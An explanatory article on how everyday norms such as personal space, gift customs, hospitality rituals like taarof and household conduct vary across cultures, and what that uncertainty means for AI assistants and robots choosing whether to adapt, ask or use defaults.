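# Cultural and local differences in everyday norms, and how AI agents should handle them

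## Everyday norms and why they leave an agent uncertain

Everyday norms are unwritten, shared expectations about ordinary behaviour in a given situation, such as whether to take off one's shoes at the door, how close to stand to a stranger, or what to bring to a dinner. They differ between countries, regions and even neighbouring homes. Most people learn them by living among others who follow them, and seldom think about them until someone gets one wrong. AI agents, programs that do tasks such as buying, booking and writing messages on a person's behalf, now act under the same expectations, often with little information about the people involved.

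Suppose a user tells an assistant to buy and send a present to a colleague who has just had a baby, and gives no other instructions. The user is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. The colleague is an affected person, someone other than the principal who will judge the act. The assistant has to decide what to buy, how much to spend, when to send it and what to write on the card, and it can get any of these wrong without breaking a law or disobeying an instruction.

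### What counts as an everyday norm

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, describe everyday norms as the unwritten rules that come with every social situation. The word "norm" has two senses, and an agent that confuses them will guess badly. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, while an injunctive norm is what they approve of. Williams and Gibbs, in *Norms*, use the word only in the second sense, to mean a shared definition of desirable behaviour rather than a statistical average of what people do.

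People's behavior can differ greatly from the norms they recognize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a hunter-gatherer people, during a famine. The Ik hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share their prey, and went out of their way to avoid receiving gifts. An observer who only counted acts of sharing would have concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, when in fact they were avoiding situations where it would apply.

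Norms also involve what people believe about each other. The same entry describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a person's preference for following a social norm depends on two beliefs: that enough people in the group follow it in that type of situation, and that enough of them expect her to follow it too, and may penalize her if she doesn't. Either belief can be false. In one study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Similarly, a colleague might not care about gift wrap but assume that everyone else in the office does.

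Surveys mostly measure injunctive norms. They ask respondents how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation and average the answers into a rating. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* limits "everyday behaviour" to conscious acts that at least some people do regularly, that most people could do if they wanted to, and that are possible almost anywhere. The underlying list came from diaries that students kept for a day and includes talking, eating, laughing, mumbling and belching. It does not include giving presents, so ratings of these acts can help the assistant only indirectly.

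Etiquette is the part of everyday norms that concerns courtesy, and breaching it is rude. Laws, by contrast, are written down and enforced by an authority, so an agent can look them up. The two sometimes overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the example of which side of the road people drive on, a social rule that legislators have also made law. An employer's written limit on gifts between staff would also be a formal rule, while the feeling that a present from a manager should be modest is etiquette.

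Morality is harder to separate from everyday norms. One test is whether a rule still applies when nobody minds it being broken. A guest can reasonably keep her shoes on if she learns that nobody in the house minds, but most people would still think it wrong to steal there even if nobody minded theft. That test assumes that moral rules are unconditional, and some people draw the line elsewhere or don't draw one. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* treats harm and fairness alongside queuing and food preparation, and leaves open the possibility that a distinct "moral" psychology is largely a product of Western history. If so, something the principal regards as a point of manners may be much more serious to the person who receives the parcel.

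### Why guessing is hard

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) try to explain how people work out what is appropriate, and what that implies for AI systems. They start with a story by the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha, an academic, is stuck overnight in Dallas and calls Kim, a friend from college. Kim sounds eager, so Martha stays with her. That night she leaves Kim's diaries on the shelf without a thought, and in the morning she helps herself to food from Kim's refrigerator. Had Martha been stuck in Tokyo, where she knows a former exchange student called Kisho, she would have hesitated to call at all. An unexpected call might be impolite, but Kisho might also feel slighted if she passed through without calling. Inviting him to dinner might be an affront to his hospitality.

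That last possibility means an agent can't assume that doing nothing is safe. In the Dallas half of the story, if Kim had hesitated even slightly, Martha would have heard it and gone to the hotel. An assistant that orders a parcel online can't notice such hesitation, because it has no voice to listen to.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm through other people's reactions. Under its shorter definition, behaviour is normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A sanction is any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval. A pattern is conventional when people reproduce it because of precedent, and generic when it holds across a large group of people who are mostly strangers. The theory is meant to explain five features of norms,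 three of which make an agent's guesses unreliable.

What is appropriate depends on the situation, the relationship between the people involved, and the culture around them. People may joke about their own fathers, for example, but a listener who agrees too heartily has overstepped. A present that is right from a close friend may be too intimate from a new manager. An agent that knows only the country still lacks information about the situation and the relationship.

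**Arbitrariness.** Many norms could have been different. People take their hats off to enter some places of worship and put them on to enter others. Leibo and colleagues recall a dispute over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three, in which religious dissenters accepted persecution rather than change. Arbitrary norms can therefore be important to people, yet an agent often cannot work them out by reasoning. It can infer that a baby will soon outgrow its clothes, but not which objects a given society considers bad presents. The 2026 paper adds that some norms turn out to be useful whatever their origin. Dietary rules, for example, may have happened to protect people from disease. Reasoning from a norm's purpose will therefore sometimes work, but the agent has no easy way to know when.

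**Informal sanction.** People show disapproval of everyday breaches, such as a tactless present, informally, and often the offender never hears it. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020) analyses 1,236 daily reports in which 257 Dutch participants described, over two weeks, breaches they had met with and their responses. Participants told someone else about the breach in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%. When they were there in person, they told someone else and confronted the offender about equally often (45.9% and 42.6%). They confronted the offender less often when they had less power than the offender and when they judged the act more wrong.

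These are self-reports from one country, and they cover immoral acts as well as rude ones, so the exact shares may not apply to presents. The pattern is still a problem for an agent that is meant to learn from its mistakes, because an offended colleague may well complain to a friend, which harms the principal's reputation and gives the assistant no correction. The form of disapproval also varies between countries. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* reports that people in countries with higher median incomes tend to regard gossip as a more appropriate response than people in lower-income countries do. Leibo and colleagues note that people can fail to recognise a sanction as one when the cultural distance is large enough.

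Not everyone accepts that sanctions belong in the definition. The Stanford entry on social norms cites anthropological work on norms without sanctions, and notes that people often conform even when they are completely anonymous. If that is right, silence after the parcel arrives is even weaker evidence that the assistant breached no norm, since it may have breached one that nobody would have enforced.

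### Four uncertainties in one errand

"The assistant does not know what is appropriate" runs together several kinds of ignorance, and what cures one may do nothing for another.

The assistant may not know which locale applies, meaning the country, region, community or household whose norms are relevant. The colleague may live in one country, have grown up in another and work in an office with its own habits about new babies. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying norms so that researchers can test language models on them, uses the country as a practical proxy but allows for wider cultural spheres and for subcultures. Leibo and colleagues treat a family's own customs as conventions of narrow scope and keep the word "norm" for rules among strangers, but the broader usage suits this problem better because an agent can offend against either. To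 identify the locale, the assistant needs information about the people, such as a delivery address, the language in which the colleague writes or a comment from the principal. Knowing every gift custom would not help, because the assistant would still not know which one to follow.

An agent that knows the locale may still not know the norm there, just as Martha knew that Kisho lived in Tokyo but didn't know the custom. The encyclopedia does help here, as would a survey or somebody who grew up in the place. The principal may not be able to help, if he or she is as unfamiliar with the colleague's customs as Martha was with Kisho's. Some norms are also hard to write down. Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit when people can state it as a rule, and implicit when they agree on cases but cannot articulate the standard, as with the distance between two people in conversation. "Do not open the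 present in front of the giver" would be an explicit norm. How warm the card should sound is probably closer to an implicit one, and a local informant may be able to judge a draft but not state a rule for writing it.

An agent may also not know whether these particular people follow the norm. A norm can exist without everyone following it, and groups tend to tolerate more deviation when a norm is new or when they don't consider it important. Leibo and colleagues argue that what is appropriate between friends and relatives depends on the history of that relationship, as when two friends take turns paying for dinner. A better or larger survey cannot settle this, because it describes the group rather than the individual colleague. It helps to know about the individuals, such as what the two colleagues have given each other before, whether the parents have circulated a list, or what a mutual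 friend thinks.

An agent may also be uncertain whether a norm that people made for each other applies to a machine acting for one of them. Cheng and colleagues separate norms between humans from norms between a human and an AI system. They cite research in which people relaxed expectations such as reciprocity when dealing with a machine, and note that people may expect an AI system to be more deferential than a human would be. They class table manners as norms that apply only among humans for now, because AI systems don't eat in restaurants.

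The present doesn't fit neatly into either category. The norm holds between principal and colleague, but the assistant chooses the present and may write the card. If part of the point of a present is that somebody took trouble over it, it is unclear whether one that software picked in four seconds still counts, or whether the card may say "I chose this for you". Work such as *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) has begun to treat relations between people and AI systems as a subject of its own, but research into existing gift customs can't find a settled answer if there isn't one yet. According to Leibo and colleagues, conventions rest on precedent and no individual can change them alone, so neither the assistant nor its developer can simply declare what the custom is. They can, however, leave the decision to someone entitled to make it. The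 principal can decide what goes out in his or her name, or the developer can adopt a rule, such as that the assistant never claims a personal effort the principal did not make.

### Three policies

An agent facing these uncertainties has three broad policies. It can adapt by working out the locale and following the norm there. It can ask the principal or someone else a clarifying question before it acts. Or it can fall back on a default that does not depend on the locale, often a cautious choice that causes offence almost nowhere, even if it isn't ideal for any particular place.

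Each policy is exposed to different uncertainties. To adapt, an agent must know both the locale and its norm, and must assume that the colleague is typical of the place. Asking the principal works well for facts about the colleague and poorly for customs that the principal has never encountered. A default requires knowing neither the locale nor its norm, though somebody still has to decide in advance whose name to put on the card and what to write on it. Most authors combine the three, and few would have an agent ask about everything or send every new parent the same blanket. Authors disagree mainly about which policy should come first and what should make an agent switch to another. The answer depends partly on how bad a breach, a needless question and a bland present each are, and partly on how much the norms really differ.

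## How personal space, gifts, hospitality and household conduct differ

Differences in everyday norms are easier to establish for some kinds of conduct than for others. Psychologists have surveyed thousands of people in dozens of countries about how close a stranger may stand, and have run experiments on how recipients react to presents. Advice on table manners and on conduct in someone's home often comes from etiquette guides, whose writers describe a custom without counting how many people follow it. An agent therefore has reason to trust the measurements more than the guides. Some mistakes are also harder to correct than others. A robot that stands too close can step back, but an assistant can't take back flowers associated with funerals once the host has unwrapped them.

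### Personal space

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall set out the classic account of personal space in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) summarises the four zones into which he divided the space around a person. The intimate zone, for close relationships, extends to about 46 centimetres. The personal zone, for friends, runs from there to 122 centimetres, and the social zone, for more formal dealings, to 210. In the public zone beyond that, people raise their voices and make little eye contact. Standing closer exposes people to more of each other's warmth, smell and touch, and Hall thought that people use distance to control this exposure.

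Hall also held that a distance that is intimate in one culture may be only personal or social in another. He sorted societies by geography into "contact" cultures (Southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries), whose members stand close and touch often, and "noncontact" cultures (North America, Northern Europe and Asia). Sorokowska and colleagues point out that the evidence for this was often anecdotal. Many early comparisons used foreign and native students in the United States, and later studies gave mixed results, especially for Asia.

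The researchers therefore ran their own survey in 2013, with 8,943 participants in 42 countries. They recruited through advertisements, personal contacts and shopping centres rather than from university classes. Each participant saw a drawing of two human-like figures, one at each end of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres. Participants imagined being Person A and marked where Person B should stop to keep a conversation comfortable. They did this three times, for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person. The researchers chose a drawing because it depends very little on language.

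MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) reports that participants in Argentina accepted the smallest distance from a stranger, about 31 inches (79 centimetres), followed by those in Peru, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Austria. The British Psychological Society puts the largest distance at about 140 centimetres, in Romania. In Hall's terms, the average Argentine participant would talk to a stranger at a distance meant for friends, while the average Romanian would stay in the social zone.

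Hall's contact regions don't predict this order. Argentina and Peru fit, but Austria and Ukraine lie outside those regions, and Bulgaria is near one end of the list while neighbouring Romania is at the other. Romania's position may be partly due to chance, because its sample of 56 people was the smallest in the survey. The high proportion of women in that sample, 48 of the 56, is a smaller concern. Women generally wanted more distance from strangers, but the difference between the sexes was less than 4 centimetres, which explains very little of a 60-centimetre range.

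Developers should be careful about using the worldwide average distances that Sorokowska and colleagues report, which are 135.1 centimetres for strangers, 91.7 for acquaintances and 31.9 for close people. These may not be true averages, because the same three numbers appear in the paper's statistical table as intercepts, the values the model predicts when every other variable equals zero. An average of 135 centimetres would also be oddly high for countries that range from about 80 to 140.

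Sorokowska and colleagues tested several features of countries, including human development, population growth, infectious disease and favouritism towards one's own group, but only average temperature predicted the distances. For each additional degree, people let strangers come about 0.8 centimetres closer but kept people they were close to about 1.3 centimetres further away. The researchers speculate that this reversal may arise because people in cold countries use closeness to keep warm, or because people in hot countries are avoiding infection.

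The reversal means that an agent can't store one "closeness" value for each country. The distance a country's participants wanted from strangers predicted the distance they wanted from acquaintances fairly well (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match), but predicted their distance from intimates much less well (0.38).

Age and sex had small effects on average. Women wanted 3.7 centimetres more distance from strangers than men did, and 2.7 centimetres more from acquaintances. Each decade of age added just under a centimetre to the distance people wanted from acquaintances and close people, but had no clear effect with strangers. The difference between the sexes varied across countries, and with strangers it was especially large in Switzerland, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Hong Kong, Brazil, Austria and India. The drawing didn't show whether Person B was a man or a woman, so some of the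 difference may depend on whom participants imagined.

People also differ in how much personal space they want for reasons unrelated to where they live. PsyPost's *people with a history of child maltreatment prefer larger social distances* describes a study in several countries. In each country, participants who reported more childhood maltreatment wanted more distance from both strangers and friends. An agent can't infer such a history from someone's address, and trying to would be intrusive.

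All these distances come from marks participants made on paper, and as the British Psychological Society notes, nobody observed how they actually stood. The main survey also predates the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments told people to keep apart, so the distances may have changed even if the order of countries has not.

Most AI agents have no body, so they can get personal space wrong only indirectly, for example by booking two strangers a café table so small that their knees touch. The strangers can usually fix this by moving a chair.

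### How near a robot may come

The problem is more direct for a robot. *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots* (Eresha, Häring and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of 12 Arab and 12 German participants with Nao, a humanoid robot 56 centimetres tall. The robots stood still and silent with their lights on. In one task, participants placed a second robot near the first, as if the two were having a friendly conversation. In another, they placed the second robot and then chose where to stand to join the conversation.

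Arab and German participants both placed the two conversing robots about 40 centimetres apart, and widened the gap to about 60 centimetres when a person was going to join. The groups differed only in how far they themselves stood from the robots, with Arab participants averaging 66 centimetres and German participants 86. Eresha and colleagues suggest that participants followed their own culture's norm when positioning themselves but didn't regard the robots as members of that culture.

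The 20-centimetre gap between the groups was no larger than the spread within them. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average, was 20 centimetres for the Arab participants and 26 for the Germans. If the distances follow a bell curve, the Arab participant would stand further away in roughly a quarter of random pairings of one Arab and one German participant. A robot that relied only on people's backgrounds would often be wrong about individuals.

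The communication scholar Stella Ting-Toomey gives the average conversational distance for European Americans as about 51 centimetres, and the ideal for two Arabs as 23 to 25. Eresha and colleagues doubted that these figures for humans would apply to a robot so much smaller than a person. The figures also don't match the 42-country survey, where even the Argentine participants wanted 79 centimetres from a stranger. A distance in centimetres is of little use to an agent that doesn't know how it was measured and who was talking to whom.

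In a second experiment, the robots approached the people. Two robots talked to each other, turned to the participant, walked over, said "hello" and carried on in gibberish. They stopped at 65 centimetres in one version and 85 in the other. Both groups split evenly between the two versions, which the researchers had not expected. About half the participants hadn't noticed that the distances differed. The gibberish and faulty eye contact unsettled several of them, and two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack.

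Among those who did notice the distance, five of six Arabs preferred the nearer version and four of seven Germans the further one, but these numbers are far too small to support a conclusion. Anxiety about robots, which the researchers had measured beforehand, was a clearer predictor. Participants who preferred the nearer version averaged 2.75 on a scale of negative attitudes towards robots, against 3.68 for those who preferred the further one, while Arabs and Germans had almost the same average. For this group, a designer might have learned more by asking whether robots made people nervous than by asking where they were from.

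"Arab" is also a broad label. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia about the roles, appearance and abilities they want in a robot. Preferences differed between the German and Arab participants, and also between countries with similar cultural backgrounds. The survey did not focus on distance, but it gives a reason to doubt that one "Arab setting" would suit people in both Cairo and Riyadh.

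In *Making Appearances*, Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) found that people were more lenient when a robot violated a social norm than when a human did, and that a robot could soften the effect by communicating its intent. A robot that has come too close can therefore stop, back away, signal what it will do next and watch for a reaction. Mistakes about personal space are probably the easiest to correct of those considered here, provided the robot detects the person's discomfort, though someone who thinks the robot is about to attack may react before it can correct itself.

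### What etiquette guides rest on

Etiquette guides cover far more customs than surveys do, and an agent that looks up how to behave will soon find one. The Cultural Atlas, an Australian website, is among the more carefully documented. International Education Services, the broadcaster SBS and the government agency Multicultural NSW started it together in 2016.

Cultural Atlas' *Our Process* describes how the team writes cultural profiles. Researchers start with existing sources, interview community members and revise the text. Community members, researchers and academics then review it, and SBS gives final approval. After publication, the researchers check every comment from readers. This process should catch claims that people from the culture find plainly wrong, but it doesn't measure how common a norm is or how much people care about it. A reader learns that guests in Iran usually bring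 a small gift, but not whether 60% or 95% of them do, or how much a host minds when someone arrives with nothing.

According to Cultural Atlas' *FAQ*, its informants are mostly based in Australia, and its more than 70 profiles cover the country's largest migrant populations. Cultural Atlas' *About* adds that the profiles describe what a first-generation migrant is likely to be familiar with, and that people who left decades ago may understand the culture differently from those who live there today. A profile may also give extra attention to a minority religion because many migrants to Australia belong to it. An assistant that used Cultural Atlas to choose a present for somebody in Tehran would be relying partly on what Iranians in Australia regard as typical.

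The same page warns readers not to use the profiles to form expectations of a person based on where they come from. An assistant would be making this mistake if it ordered red wrapping paper because it saw a Chinese surname.

Guides also borrow from one another, so agreement between them may come from the same few informants. Bowling Green State University's *china cultural profile*, for example, cites the Cultural Atlas and a book by DeMente for its advice on personal space and touch. It puts the Chinese comfort zone one to three feet closer than the American one. The upper figure is hard to believe, at least for strangers, because three feet is 91 centimetres, and the two extremes in the 42-country survey, Argentina and Romania, differ by only about 60 centimetres.

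The profile adds that Chinese people mostly keep hugging, arm-holding and back-slapping for family and good friends. If both claims are right, people can stand close without touching much, which doesn't fit Hall's division of cultures into contact and noncontact. An agent should therefore treat distance and touch as separate questions. A robot that offers a new acquaintance a hug makes a different and more noticeable mistake than one that stands half a step too close.

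### Gifts

Suppose the colleague with the new baby lives in Shanghai. Debrett's *International Etiquette* advises against giving clocks, knives, letter openers or scissors there, because they are traditionally taboo, and against yellow chrysanthemums, which are for graves. Even numbers other than four are auspicious, so a pair of something is ideal. The wrapping should be red or yellow, not white, black or blue. An assistant that chose four muslin cloths in pale blue paper would go against the advice on number and wrapping colour, even though the cloths would be useful for a baby.

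The taboo on giving clocks comes from a pun. Windhorse Tour's *Cultural cues* explains that the Mandarin phrase for giving someone a clock (*sòngzhōng*) sounds the same as the one for attending a funeral. The taboo applies only to clocks given as gifts, so an assistant can still buy one for the principal's own kitchen. Travel to China, an anonymous travel site and a weaker source, gives similar explanations for umbrellas, because the word sounds like "to separate", and pears, because the word sounds like "parting".

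These taboos are less arbitrary than they look to someone who doesn't speak Mandarin. A language model that knows how the words sound might guess some of them without having read about them, but it would probably also invent many that nobody observes, because many Mandarin words sound alike.

General advice can conflict with a specific taboo. Cultural Atlas' *Chinese Culture* lists tea, cigarettes, fruit, chocolates and cake among the gifts that friends bring when they visit. An assistant following that advice could order a mixed fruit basket that includes pears, which are taboo as a gift. A list of customary gifts also helps little unless the agent considers the occasion. Cigarettes, for example, would be a strange gift for the parents of a newborn.

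The guides give little information about how many people would mind. Debrett's notes that younger people take the taboos much less seriously, though it still recommends caution, and Windhorse Tour describes the clock taboo as strongest among the elderly. The colleague might find a clock funny, but her mother, who is staying to help with the baby, might mind.

Two societies can also share a rule for different reasons. Debrett's advises against giving alcohol in China on the grounds that many people there tolerate it poorly. Cultural Atlas' *Iraqi Culture* advises never giving it to a devout Muslim, or to any Iraqi who isn't a close friend. A Chinese colleague who collects wine would presumably be delighted with a bottle, but an observant Muslim's objection is religious and applies however good the wine is.

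Customs for giving and receiving gifts also differ. According to Debrett's, people in China give and receive with both hands, and a recipient should decline three times before accepting; Travel to China says once or twice. For Iraq, the Cultural Atlas recommends using the right hand or both hands, and not opening a gift immediately after receiving it. The University of Tehran's *Iranian Culture* advises visitors to apologise for the inadequacy of their gift. The host then usually leaves it wrapped and may put it on a table without mentioning it.

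An assistant that handles messages about gifts could easily mistake these courtesies for signs that a gift was unwanted or never arrived. If the colleague writes "this is too much, I couldn't possibly accept", the assistant might take her at her word, start a return and refund the principal. If a host says nothing about a present, the assistant might assume the delivery failed and send a message asking whether she liked it.

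Experiments on gift prices give firmer evidence than the lists of taboos. Park, Chen and Kim (2021) report five studies in which recipients most appreciated gifts whose value matched what they expected. Recipients thought the giver inconsiderate when a gift cost less than expected, and felt indebted when it cost more. The pattern was stronger among Asians than North Americans, and stronger between close friends than distant ones.

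The results of Park and colleagues suggest that an assistant which spends more on a gift to be safe may put the recipient in a difficult position. They also suggest that Debrett's is too simple in saying that in China only the gesture counts, not the expense. An overly generous gift can raise doubts about the giver's motives as well. The Cultural Atlas cautions that people in Iraq may mistake a very expensive gift for a bribe, and that in Chinese business a gift sometimes accompanies a request for a favour. An agent that sends a gift could therefore seem to be asking for something its principal never wanted.

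Cultures also differ in how people reciprocate. In the first of three experiments in *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity*, Americans exchanging favours gave back more as the exchange went on, while Singaporeans returned what they had received in kind. When the exchange consisted of taking, Singaporeans escalated and Americans responded in kind. A second experiment produced the same results with participants from Hong Kong. If an assistant sends a friend in Singapore slightly better presents each year on behalf of an American principal, the presents might therefore feel friendly to the principal but burdensome to the friend.

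How close the giver and recipient are can matter as much as the recipient's country. Pusaksrikit and Chinchanachokchai (2023) compared Thai and American recipients. Thais were more likely to accept, keep and use a gift from a close friend than one from a distant friend, and a close friend's gift did more for the relationship. Americans showed no such difference. An agent choosing a gift for a Thai recipient therefore needs to know how close the two people are. It won't find this in a guide to Thailand, but the principal could tell it in a few words.

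These experiments compare a few broad groups, and "Asians" covers many societies with different customs. The experiments are still more useful than the taboo lists for deciding how much to spend, because the researchers measured how people responded.

An agent sending a gift can easily correct most mistakes before the parcel leaves the warehouse, but very few afterwards. It can still exchange clothes of the wrong size, but if the gift offends the recipient, the agent can't undo the insult, and asking for the gift back would insult them again. Sending a more expensive replacement as an apology can also go wrong, because the recipient may then feel indebted as well as offended.

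### Hospitality and the table

In many places, hosts and guests go through a short ritual of offers and refusals in which neither side means exactly what it says. In Iran this is part of a wider system of courtesy called taarof. Cultural Atlas' *Iranian Culture* advises guests to protest politely each time somebody offers them something, and then accept. A guest who really has had enough may have to insist clearly, because the host may take the first refusals as politeness and serve more food. Chinese hosts also typically press a guest several times before they accept a refusal, according to the Cultural Atlas.

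The guides disagree on how often people in China refuse a gift before they accept it. The number probably depends on the people and the occasion, so a fixed number would be a poor rule for an agent. When offering food or drink, an agent that always accepted the first "no" would leave some guests hungry, while one that always offered three times would pester people whose first answer was final. Pestering is the worse mistake when people refuse because of an allergy, a religious rule or a drinking problem.

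Taarof also applies to payment. Culture Trip's *A Breakdown of Tarof in Iran, and How to Navigate it* describes taxi drivers, shopkeepers and waiters who tell customers that there is nothing to pay but still expect payment. An assistant that arranges a taxi, translates the driver's words correctly and records the fare as zero would leave the driver unpaid. It could pay later if it had kept the driver's details, but the driver may already have told others that the passenger didn't pay.

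Other polite phrases can mislead an agent that keeps a calendar or task list. Apart from these first ritual refusals, a plain "no" in Iran can sound rude and may suggest that the speaker wants to end the relationship. The Cultural Atlas recommends something like "I'll see what I can do" instead. An assistant might record that as a promise and start sending reminders. It might also take a grand offer literally when the speaker intended only a token gesture. Either mistake is easy to undo while it exists only in the assistant's notes, but it becomes embarrassing once the assistant acts on it, for instance by thanking someone for the loan of a car.

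A clean plate can also mean different things in different places. The Cultural Atlas says that eating everything generally shows enjoyment in Iran, and it suggests taking little at first because having further servings is a great compliment. Travel to China says that leaving food is fine in China because it suggests the host provided more than enough. That claim comes from a single anonymous page, so an agent shouldn't rely on it much. If it is right, a serving robot that refills every empty plate would please some hosts in Tehran but give unwanted food to guests in Beijing who only meant to finish what they had taken.

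Some table customs depend on who is present. According to the Cultural Atlas, Chinese table etiquette shows deference to age, so a robot that serves the nearest person first, or an assistant that seats guests alphabetically, could slight a grandfather even if its behavior looks fine to its developers. The agent would need to know the guests' ages and relationships, which differ from one dinner to the next even within one family.

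Several of these guides cover which hand to use when passing an object. The advice for gifts is to use both hands in China, and the right hand or both in Iraq. A designer could reasonably consider this advice when a robot passes a plate or cup too. Using two hands would satisfy both guides, but a one-armed robot can't do that, and if its only arm is on the left, a software update can't fix the problem.

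Visiting customs may conflict with how an AI agent schedules appointments. The Cultural Atlas reports that Chinese friends and relatives often arrive unannounced, and that people use invitations mainly for formal occasions, when guests are generally punctual. An assistant that screens visitors and tells an aunt to book a slot would be treating family like business contacts. This breach is easier to repair than most because the principal can call the aunt and apologise, but the assistant must first tell the principal that it turned her away.

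### Inside the home

Conduct inside a home varies between households, so a rule for a whole country covers less of it. For example, the University of Tehran advises visitors to an Iranian home to check whether the host is wearing shoes. This advice would work equally well in Oslo or Osaka. A robot with a camera can follow it, but an assistant that writes to a repair technician before a visit can't see whether the resident is wearing shoes and would have to ask.

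Mistakes about rooms and possessions can be more serious than a wet footprint, which somebody can clean up. Martha knew without being told that she could take food from Kim's refrigerator but should leave the diaries alone. A domestic robot told to "tidy the bedroom" has to make many judgments of that kind, such as whether it may open a drawer, read an envelope to see where it belongs, or move a photograph from where someone put it after a funeral.

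Where a robot may go in a home depends partly on what sort of visitor it is. A guest normally stays out of the bedroom, but a cleaner has to go in. Some customs also apply specifically to household staff. According to the University of Tehran, Iranians commonly give new bank notes or gold coins at No Ruz, the Iranian New Year, to servants and others who have provided services during the year. A robot fits none of these roles exactly. Some families may treat it as an appliance that can go anywhere, while others may treat it more like a stranger with a camera and keep it out of the bedroom.

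Members of one household may also disagree about which rooms a robot may enter. A mother may be happy for it to put away laundry in every room, while her teenage son considers his own room off limits. She may be the principal who gives the order, but he is affected because the robot opens his drawers. A visiting grandparent from another country may have different expectations from both of them.

The errors also differ in whether they can be undone. A robot can put a chair back if it recorded where the chair stood, and it can move a cup to the right shelf after someone corrects it. It cannot undo throwing away a dried umbilical cord that the parents were keeping, or showing a guest a room that the family never opens to visitors.

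## The case for adapting to the place

An agent that followed local custom would avoid many of these mistakes. It wouldn't send a clock as a gift to someone in Shanghai, or record an Iranian taxi ride as free because the driver waved the money away. Supporters of adaptation want agents to behave much like considerate visitors.

### Why local norms should come first

People who belong to two cultures routinely switch between them, thinking and behaving in line with whichever one fits the setting. Psychologists call this frame switching. *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit* (West, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls such people "cultural chameleons" and reviews earlier research on them. In one study, Mexican Americans who described their personalities in Spanish gave answers more like those of Mexicans, while those who used English gave answers more like those of other Americans. Researchers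 have generally regarded frame switching as a useful skill because it helps people feel competent and accepted in both groups.

People with only one culture also adjust their judgments to the place. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) surveyed 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about conflicts between a local norm and someone's personal preference, and chose which should take priority. The country where the scene was set predicted their choices better than their own country did, while age and gender made little difference. An agent that ignored the place would miss the factor that most affected these people's answers.

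Supporters also argue from fairness. A system that doesn't try to adapt still has customs it learned from its training data. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT models tended to answer questions about values as people in Western countries would, unless the prompt named another culture. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots to recommend universities and neighbourhoods to American users. If a request gave no hint of the user's race, the recommendations resembled those for White users, so everyone else had to reveal more about themselves to get suggestions that fitted equally well. The researchers argue that ignoring identity when it matters to a user's goals would be "refusing those users the same service" that others get.

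That study concerned race in one country, but the same reasoning applies to manners. An assistant that learned about gift-giving mostly from American shopping sites will serve American households better than others, even if nobody intended it to.

The third argument is that the recipient judges the gift by her own standards. The colleague who unwraps the present sees a gift from the principal, not the output of a program that lacked information, and the principal may never get a chance to explain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *NORMCRAFT* that "the same scenario can carry different or conflicting social expectations across cultures". Their example is a request for sunscreen advice, where a good answer in some places would also mention suitable clothing.

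### Adaptation as inference

An agent seldom knows the locale for certain, so adapting involves two estimates. The agent has to judge how likely each locale is, given the cultural cues it has seen, and what would be appropriate in each. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, give a formula that combines the two:

P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

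Here X is everything the agent has seen, B is a possible background, and y is a possible answer. For each background, the agent multiplies the probability that y is the right answer for someone with that background by the probability of the background. It then adds up the results.

Suppose the colleague with the new baby works in Manchester and has a Chinese surname. The assistant has found two presents, a nursery clock and a blanket. From the address and the surname, it estimates a 70% chance that the household follows British gift customs and a 30% chance that it follows Chinese ones. Under British customs, the clock is the better present with probability 0.60 and the blanket with probability 0.40. Under Chinese customs, where a clock recalls a funeral, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. (These are illustrative numbers, not survey results.) The sums are:

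- Clock: 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435
- Blanket: 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.565

An assistant that considered only the most likely locale would assume British customs (probability 0.60, against 0.40 for the other locale) and buy the clock. An assistant that weighted both locales would buy the blanket, which does reasonably well under either set of customs. Both methods would choose the clock only if the assistant were more than about 82% sure that British customs applied.

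New cues change the weights. Suppose the principal mentions that the colleague's mother has flown in from Shanghai to help, and the assistant thinks this is four times as likely in a household that follows Chinese customs as in one that follows British customs. The odds of Chinese to British customs rise from 30:70 to 120:70, which makes Chinese customs 63% likely. The blanket's probability then rises to about 75%.

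The formula accounts for how likely an answer is to be right, but not how bad a wrong answer would be. If the assistant were 90% sure that British customs applied, the formula would rank the clock first, even though a 10% chance of alluding to a funeral may be worse than giving a slightly duller present. An agent can account for this by assigning each outcome a value and weighting the values by how likely the outcomes are. It should also use the weights to choose one complete action rather than blend several. For example, a robot that is 70% sure a guest expects a handshake and 30% sure he expects a bow should do one or the other.

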